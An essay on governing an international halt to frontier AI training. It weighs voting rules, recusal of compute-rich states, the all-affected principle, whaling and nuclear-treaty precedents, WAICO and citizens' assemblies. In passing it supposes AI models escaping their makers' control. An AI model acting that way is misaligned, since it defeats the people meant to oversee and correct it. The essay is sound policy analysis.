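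In 2010 Sunday Times reporters posed as agents of a billionaire who wanted votes against whaling, and secretly filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating over bribes, according to Jamaica Observer's *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010). Deutsche Welle's *Whaling commission moves toward transparency* (2011) notes that the newspaper had accused both Japan and Britain of paying other countries' membership dues. In 2011 the International Whaling Commission agreed to accept dues only by transfer from government bank accounts, which blocked such payments but did not restrict development aid.

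The three-quarters rule gave more protection. In 2006 the whaling side won a non-binding declaration against the moratorium by 33 votes to 32, far short of the three-quarters majority needed to lift the ban. At the 2026 meeting in Hobart, supporters of a resolution that opened a path back to commercial whaling failed again, and Grenada withdrew the text on the last day (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). If all 89 members vote, 23 can keep the ban in place. But the rule did not stop Japan from leaving the Commission in 2019 and resuming commercial whaling in its own waters.

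Recruiting votes would bring far larger rewards under an AI halt. Members could at least make new parties wait several years before voting on whether to end the halt.

### Should conflicted states stand aside?

A recusal rule, which would bar states with a conflict of interest from voting, would need a clearer test than the Security Council's. The treaty could exclude every state with more than, say, 5% of the world's compute. This would cover the United States and China, but not the Netherlands, which earns money from chipmaking machines, or Malaysia, which hosts other countries' chips. If the test covered every state with a financial stake, few informed voters would remain.

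The excluded states would also know the most about the technology. They could still give evidence, as a party does in court, so the voting states could draw on that knowledge. Getting the excluded states to comply would be harder. The United States, which has about 72% of the world's compute, would have to obey a decision it had no vote on, and no court could force it to.

The remaining voters would not be neutral either. A country building its first large data centres might vote to prolong the halt until it had caught up, whatever the evidence about safety. Another might expect cheap access to new models and vote to end the halt.

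Weaker remedies let every state keep its vote. A compulsory register could list governments' shares in chip companies, their income from chip sales, and their aid to other members. A second remedy, borrowed from company law, is a double majority that includes a separate majority of states without large holdings. A third gives votes to continue the halt more weight than votes to end it. The International Whaling Commission's three-quarters threshold has this effect, since it is equivalent to counting each vote against a change three times.

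Suppose a halt has 40 members with one vote each, and five of them have large holdings of compute. In the first case, all five want to end the halt, along with 17 of the other 35. In the second, all five want to continue the halt, but 19 of the others want to end it.

| Rule for ending the halt | Large holders want to resume | Large holders want to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all members | 22 of 40: halt ends | 19 of 40: halt continues |
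| Large holders stand aside | 17 of 35: halt continues | 19 of 35: halt ends |
| Majority of all members and of the other 35 | Halt continues | Halt continues |
| Three-quarters of all members | Halt continues | Halt continues |

The separate majority and the higher threshold stop the large holders from ending the halt for selfish reasons, but only recusal also stops them from prolonging it. The higher threshold even makes prolonging it easier, because five large holders would need only six allies to block an end that the other 29 members wanted. Disclosure may persuade some governments to discount a conflicted state's arguments, but it does not change the vote counts, and publishing aid figures did not end the recruiting of votes on whaling.

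The separate majority is probably the best of these remedies for the decision to end a halt. It guards against the mistake that is hardest to reverse, and the leading states would keep their votes and a reason to stay in the agreement. They could still prolong the halt to protect a lead, which is a real drawback. Recusal suits narrower decisions, such as whether one company's training run deserves an exemption. The company's home state would give up its vote only on that run, and being denied the exemption would hardly be a reason to leave the agreement.

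## Should capability or exposure to harm decide who votes?

Requiring a separate majority of states without large compute holdings assumes that those states should have votes. Their claim to a vote rests on the affected-interests principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, state broadly that anyone affected by a decision should have some influence over it. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, use a stricter version, in which a person should have a say "if and only if that decision affects her interests". The stricter version also excludes people whom the decision does not affect, however powerful they are.

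Applied to a halt, the argument has three steps:

1. Everyone whose interests a decision could affect should have a say in it.
2. Ending a halt too early could harm everyone on Earth.
3. So everyone has a claim to a say in ending it.

Fung and Gray illustrate the first step with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms, but only the governments of Texas and the United States have authority over the site, and neither intervenes. A large training run in Texas would similarly affect other countries that have no authority over it.

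Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that grouping voters by geography was only ever a proxy for grouping people who affect each other. Neighbours did so more often, in more ways, more deeply and more predictably than people who lived far apart. A disastrous model from an American data centre would affect a Kenyan at most once, and perhaps never, but the effect could be fatal. Goodin accepts that one unlikely encounter can matter more than many regular ones, and gives the example of meeting an oncologist. He also suggests that distant people could vote only on the kinds of law that seriously affect them, so a Kenyan could have a say on training limits but not on American taxes.

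A government that thinks superintelligence poses no threat to human survival can reject the second step. It would still have to consider milder harms that cross borders, such as attacks on computer networks.

The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because people can have a say without having a vote. Fung and Gray count the right to speak in a council as influence, and they even count a duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people. A frontier state could therefore accept all three steps and offer the rest of the world only a hearing. A hearing would be a poor substitute for a vote if the decision went wrong, since people who were heard and ignored could not reopen the matter after a catastrophe.

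The principle doesn't favour keeping the halt, because it also supports giving a say to patients who might die waiting for a new treatment and to people in poor countries who need faster growth. If AI would have added one percentage point a year to a country's growth, a ten-year delay would leave incomes there almost a tenth lower than they could have been.

### Equal votes or votes in proportion to stakes

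Political theorists disagree about how much say each person should get. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, took the most sweeping position, which Fung and Gray summarise as giving everyone in the world a vote, cast through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) would instead give people power in proportion to what they have at stake. They accept equal votes in ordinary elections because citizens' stakes are roughly comparable. When stakes are very unequal, they think equal votes disrespect the people with the most to lose, whom a majority with less at stake can overrule. Merely feeling strongly about an issue does not usually count as having a stake in it.

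Angell and Huseby compare equal votes with votes weighted by stakes in an example where three people vote on three proposals. Each person wants a different proposal, which matters enormously to her and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. With votes weighted by stakes, each person has more than half of the votes on the proposal she wants, so all three pass.

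If the only danger is extinction, everyone's stake is roughly the same and both approaches lead to equal votes. They can lead to very different results once the benefits of AI count too. Suppose a halt's members can resume training now or wait another year. Of every 100 people, 99 are healthy and have 40 years to live. The other has a fatal disease and two years to live, and resuming now would give her an extra 10% chance of a cure that adds 20 years. The healthy people gain nothing from resuming early. Each person's stake is the number of years of life she can expect to gain or lose:

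| Chance that resuming now kills everyone | Stake of a healthy person | Stake of a patient | Patients' share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.4 years | 2 years | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 years | 2 years | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.004 years | 2 years | 83% |

The patients would have 1% of the votes in every case if votes were equal, but their share of proportional votes depends almost entirely on the chance of disaster, which is what the governments disagree about. The governments would have to settle that question before they could allocate the votes. This is a good practical reason for equal votes on ending a halt, even for someone who thinks proportional votes are fairer in principle.

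Proportional votes are more workable for narrow decisions. If a hospital wanted an exemption to train a model for a disease found mainly in West Africa, West African governments could reasonably have extra voting weight. Their stake would be easy to identify, as long as inspectors could make sure the model stayed where it was.

Chip owners might also claim extra votes in proportion to their stake, because they stand to lose billions of dollars. Angell and Huseby respond to the general worry that proportional votes would favour the rich. They argue that a large sum of money is not necessarily a strong interest, and that a small group of poor people who could lose a site important to their way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire who has invested there. They base proportional voting on personal autonomy, which they think matters most for people who have little of it. On this view,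 an investor with an idle data centre has a weak claim to votes compared with a patient whose life is at stake or a poor family whose income is.

### Who counts as affected?

One objection is that nobody can identify the affected people before the decision. Suppose a council votes on whether a company may train a model for designing drugs. Refusing would harm patients who needed the drugs, while agreeing could harm people everywhere if somebody stole the model to design a pathogen. The list of voters would therefore depend on the result. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any of the options might affect. This greatly enlarges the electorate in most areas of politics, but it changes little for a halt, because both ending and prolonging it could affect almost everyone.

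One objection to the wide version of the principle is that nearly everything affects nearly everyone. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whose wording popularized the principle, repeated a friend's half-serious suggestion that Latin Americans should vote in American elections. Dahl still thought the principle was very likely the best general rule for deciding whom to include. Some theorists limit it to especially important interests, such as those that justice protects. An early death counts under any version, but slower growth may not count under a narrower one. Narrowing the principle therefore makes it more practical but may exclude some people whom a long halt would hurt.

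A rival principle gives a say only to people who must obey a decision. Every member of the halt would then have a say, since each must keep its own developers within the limit. But countries outside the agreement would have none, even though a model that escaped its makers' control would be just as dangerous there.

The most serious objection is that the principle is about people, while treaties give votes to states, whose governments may disagree with their citizens. In the United States, the Trump administration has rejected a slowdown, although between 55% and 77% of adults in five national polls from 2026 thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The polls used different questions and were not about an international halt, so they don't show that Americans would vote for one. But they suggest that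 an American delegate who voted to resume training might be acting against the wishes of most Americans. Citizens of China and the Gulf monarchies have even less control over how their governments would vote.

A government may represent its citizens poorly, but if Kenya's government has no vote, Kenyans have no say at all. The governments of frontier states represent their citizens no better. The objection is therefore no reason to move votes from the exposed states to the capable ones, though it is a reason to count people instead of governments.

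Earlier arguments for weighting national votes by population, or by its square root, considered yes-or-no questions. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) studied choices along a scale, which fit a halt better if its members have to choose a new compute limit. They found that to give individuals equal influence, weights should follow the square root of population if people's preferences do not depend on where they live, but should move towards plain population if opinion divides along national lines. Opinion on AI would probably divide that way, because people in a leading country would gain from resuming development in ways that others would not.

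### What capability can justify

Most arguments for giving frontier states extra votes are based on their power, their role in carrying out the decision, or their knowledge. These three reasons support quite different privileges.

The argument for giving powerful countries more say is that the United States and China will not join otherwise. Neither wants a halt now. Hendrix reports that in September President Trump defended the American lead with the words "whoever wins AI, wins". If a veto would bring such a government into the agreement, other countries might sensibly grant it one. But the veto would be a concession, and granting it wouldn't show that the government had a right to it. Similarly, a town may find it worthwhile to pay a factory to stop polluting its river even if the factory had no right to pollute.

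Whether a veto is a right or a concession affects how the treaty should be written. If frontier states had a right to a veto, they could keep it forever. A concession needs to last only as long as a state could wreck the halt, so the members could make it expire unless they renewed it. They should also concede no more than necessary. A veto over ending the halt would let the United States stop others from resuming, but would not let it resume under the treaty when everyone else objected. Votes in proportion to compute would, because about 72% of the total is located there. The rest of the world could therefore grant the veto and refuse the weighted vote.

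A government eager to train AI models may see no value in such a veto. If so, the argument from power shows only that others would have to offer it more to join, not that they owe it more.

Another argument is that those who must carry out a decision should make it, which supports votes for many more countries than the frontier states. The United States and China would have to keep their own data centres within the limit, so they have a fair claim to be heard when others want to prolong the halt. But Malaysia would have to police foreign-owned data centres, the Netherlands would have to control sales of chipmaking machines, and every member would have to admit inspectors. If the halt ended, governments everywhere would have to deal with any cyberattacks and job losses that followed.

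A government that must find and pay for the inspectors should have a strong say in how inspections work. It has a weaker claim to a say in ending the halt, because ending it only permits training.

One argument for giving more votes to states with more AI capability is that the people who build AI understand it best. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's mission to the UN, describes a gap in expertise between the leading companies and the governments trying to supervise them. A council that ignored those companies' engineers would be reckless. But the knowledge belongs to individuals, who can give evidence whether or not their government has extra votes. Many of them also work for companies that want to train AI models, which is why a council might ask a state with a conflict of interest to stand aside on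 some decisions.

Technical knowledge also answers only part of the question. An engineer might be able to estimate the chance that a new model escapes control, but has no special authority on how large a chance people should accept in return for earlier medicines, which is a matter of values. Xiyue (2026) makes a similar distinction in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, leaving urgent technical decisions to others but giving ordinary citizens a role in choosing values and acceptable levels of risk. The argument from knowledge could justify requiring a technical panel's approval before the members vote, but it can't justify letting the panelists' home countries decide alone.

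### Would the other states accept the result?

Governments have often accepted unequal votes. Forethought cites a study of international organisations founded after the Second World War, in which about 45% used majority voting, 35% used unanimity and 20% used weighted votes. Weighted votes are most common in development banks and commodity organisations. Security organisations are more likely than others to require unanimity, and a halt is closer to their work than to a bank's.

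States will even join a new organisation in which they have few votes. Britain has about 3% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China led the effort to create, and the Netherlands has about 1%. But a small shareholder in a bank can still benefit from its loans and contracts. A small member of a halt mainly gets protection, which it loses if the large members decide badly. Developing countries drew a similar distinction in the 1960s and 1970s. They campaigned against weighted votes in general, but some supported them in development banks and commodity agreements.

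Negotiators may overestimate how much an organisation's voting rule affects whether officials and citizens see it as legitimate. In a survey summarised by Forethought, staff at international organisations saw an organisation as more legitimate if its membership was regional, if groups other than states had access to it, and if its members deliberated before deciding. They thought organisations that decide by consensus were worse at solving problems. Staff may be more comfortable with an organisation than governments that are outvoted in it. Still, the survey suggests that a dual key, which requires consensus between two rivals, could look ineffective as well as unfair, and that open debate might win some acceptance even from countries with few votes.

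The behaviour of excluded states is better evidence, and the closest case is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Decades later, many states without nuclear weapons concluded that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states were not meeting that obligation. They could not make progress in the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva, because it decides by consensus.

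Austria, Mexico and others therefore went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2016 the Assembly voted to open negotiations on a ban. The negotiating conference adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the only vote against it. The treaty came into force in January 2021 and forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

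The treaty's supporters most want to change the conduct of the nine nuclear-armed states, but all nine stayed away from the negotiations and none has joined. The treaty therefore does not bind them, and none has disarmed because of it. Its supporters hope that it will make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time, as earlier treaties did for landmines.

Countries excluded from a decision to end an AI halt could likewise adopt their own treaty to keep the ban if the United States and China resumed training over their objections. That treaty would probably have as little effect on American and Chinese developers as the nuclear treaty has had on American and Chinese missiles.

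Excluded countries that wanted to resume AI development could cause more trouble than those that wanted the halt to continue. If the two great powers kept the halt going, other states that grew tired of waiting for better medicines or faster growth could set up a rival agreement to share chips and train above the limit. Nuclear-armed states can keep their bombs without anyone's help, but a halt fails if enough other countries stop enforcing it.

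### What the UN and Shanghai forums offer

Many governments want more AI, and the forums they have joined reflect this. In 2024 all 193 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which commits them to closer cooperation on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss it. Stokel-Walker reports that the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants.

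Neither body can order anyone to stop training. Oweke, who helped secure their creation, sees no chance to give them more power before a review in 2027 or 2028, though states can propose General Assembly resolutions at any time. He complains that AI companies keep asking governments to act together on safety but have not engaged seriously with the UN. Nighat Dad, a former member of the scientific panel, accepts that a few companies and their host governments control whether AI development slows or stops. She wants the UN to ensure that other countries are not "simply the track that the AI race is run on".

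China has built a forum outside the UN. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), they include Russia, Brazil, Venezuela and Serbia, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) writes that WAICO's aims range from managing AI's risks to narrowing the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. The organisation, which covers only civilian AI, is to match members' supply and demand, train people, align technical standards and encourage open-source development.

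These aims would be hard to reconcile with a halt. Open-source development spreads models that inspectors can never recall, and a government that joined to get more AI might not welcome an agreement to hold it back. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore (2026) likewise expects a focus on development and control of data to be more common in Africa and India than in the West. Equal votes for everyone might therefore end a halt sooner than Western supporters of the affected-interests principle expect.

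WAICO's voting rule is more equal than any in the plans for a halt under American and Chinese control. Its Council must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 of them could pass a proposal if all 20 voted. (Magliveras puts the minimum at 13, which is slightly less than two-thirds of 20.) China hosts the organisation but has no veto over these votes.

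China might still reject the same rule for a halt. WAICO's functions do not include deciding what China may train, so losing a vote there would do it little harm. China might also have a great deal of influence while membership is small. The agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it, and two of those three members would be enough to meet and take decisions for the organisation.

### What excluded states could withhold

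States without frontier AI still have bargaining power. Those that host foreign data centres can shut them down. The Netherlands could stop selling lithography machines, and it could also withhold the maintenance and spare parts that machines already in use depend on, which would have a faster effect.

Countries that export minerals have a slower kind of leverage. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda produce more than half of the world's tantalum, a metal used in small electronic components, and Chile mines about a quarter of the world's copper, which data centres need for wiring and power. Both metals are also used outside AI, so an embargo would raise prices for everyone. It would also deprive the exporters of income, and it would not stop chips that were already running.

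Any member can also refuse to enforce the halt, but that threat loses most of its force once the United States and China have decided to resume. Excluded states should therefore demand a say before they sign. They would do better to negotiate together, because a rich government could use trade concessions to buy off suppliers or hosts one at a time.

Such bargaining would still leave out countries like Bangladesh, which has over 170 million people and could suffer as much as any country from a disaster, but has no chip industry, few large data centres and no mineral that AI depends on. If negotiators gave votes only to countries able to cause trouble, they would extend the capability principle from two states to perhaps twenty and still leave the most exposed countries without a vote.

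### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), an essay published on 23 September, calls for asking people directly through a global citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who hear evidence and discuss a question before answering it. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

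Landemore and Tang base their case on game theory, comparing the AI race to a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Many people instead describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for the hare. In the AI race, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

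An example with invented numbers shows why trust matters so much in such a game. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each party, racing is worth 4, and slowing down while another party races is worth nothing. A party should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all the others will too. If there are nine others and each is 90% likely to keep its promise, that chance is only 39%. If inspections raised each party's reliability to 95%, the chance would rise to 63%, and slowing down would become the better choice.

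Landemore and Tang conclude that the parties need assurance rather than a world authority. Assurance requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access to their systems, but Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators whom a company engages, and who judge it against its own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose the assembly as part of the answer.

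The argument fails for any government that values winning the race above a shared slowdown. If racing were worth 12 to it instead of 4, it would not slow down however much it trusted the others. Trump's remark about winning AI suggests that his government may have this preference. It is also unclear why ordinary citizens would be good at judging whether a data centre in Beijing or Virginia is obeying a limit, since they would depend on the same inspectors as everyone else. An assembly is better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable than to checking who is obeying the limit.

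For that purpose, an assembly drawn at random from the world's population has an advantage over any vote of states, because each person would have the same chance of taking part. That is as close to equal say for all affected people as any practical body could come. Of 1,000 members, about 180 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States, and there would be about one chance in 800 that any came from Tuvalu. However, a Chinese member might not feel free to contradict Beijing, and governments that disliked the project could stop their citizens from attending.

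Critics of citizens' assemblies also doubt that they have much effect. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* objects that an exercise sponsored by OpenAI would avoid the questions most important to OpenAI's business, such as who decides when to release a new version, and that the company need not follow the results. An assembly on the pace of AI would address such a question, but the United States and China could ignore its answer just as easily. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers have focused too much on randomly chosen groups and too little on the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Once an assembly disbands, its members have no party, union or movement to defend its decisions.

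Landemore had proposed a broader consultation a month earlier, about what AI is for rather than how fast it should develop. AI companies would first use their chatbots to question hundreds of millions of people, which could produce draft principles within months. Live online discussions would then improve the draft, and national assemblies, followed by a global one, could amend or replace it. Companies have already tried some of these methods. Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022, and Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week.

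Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, and that AI models may distort what people tell them. *The Economist* compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent. A vote on a halt would have a further problem, because the companies running the first stage would profit from one of the answers. Landemore expects the result to carry moral weight without being enforceable, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

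Campaigners for a Citizens' Track on AI are already trying to make local assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of the UN's Global Dialogue. If a halt existed, member governments could ask such an assembly to set the highest acceptable risk before any developer had a model waiting for approval. Experts would then estimate whether resuming training would stay within that limit, and both the limit and the estimate would be public before governments voted.
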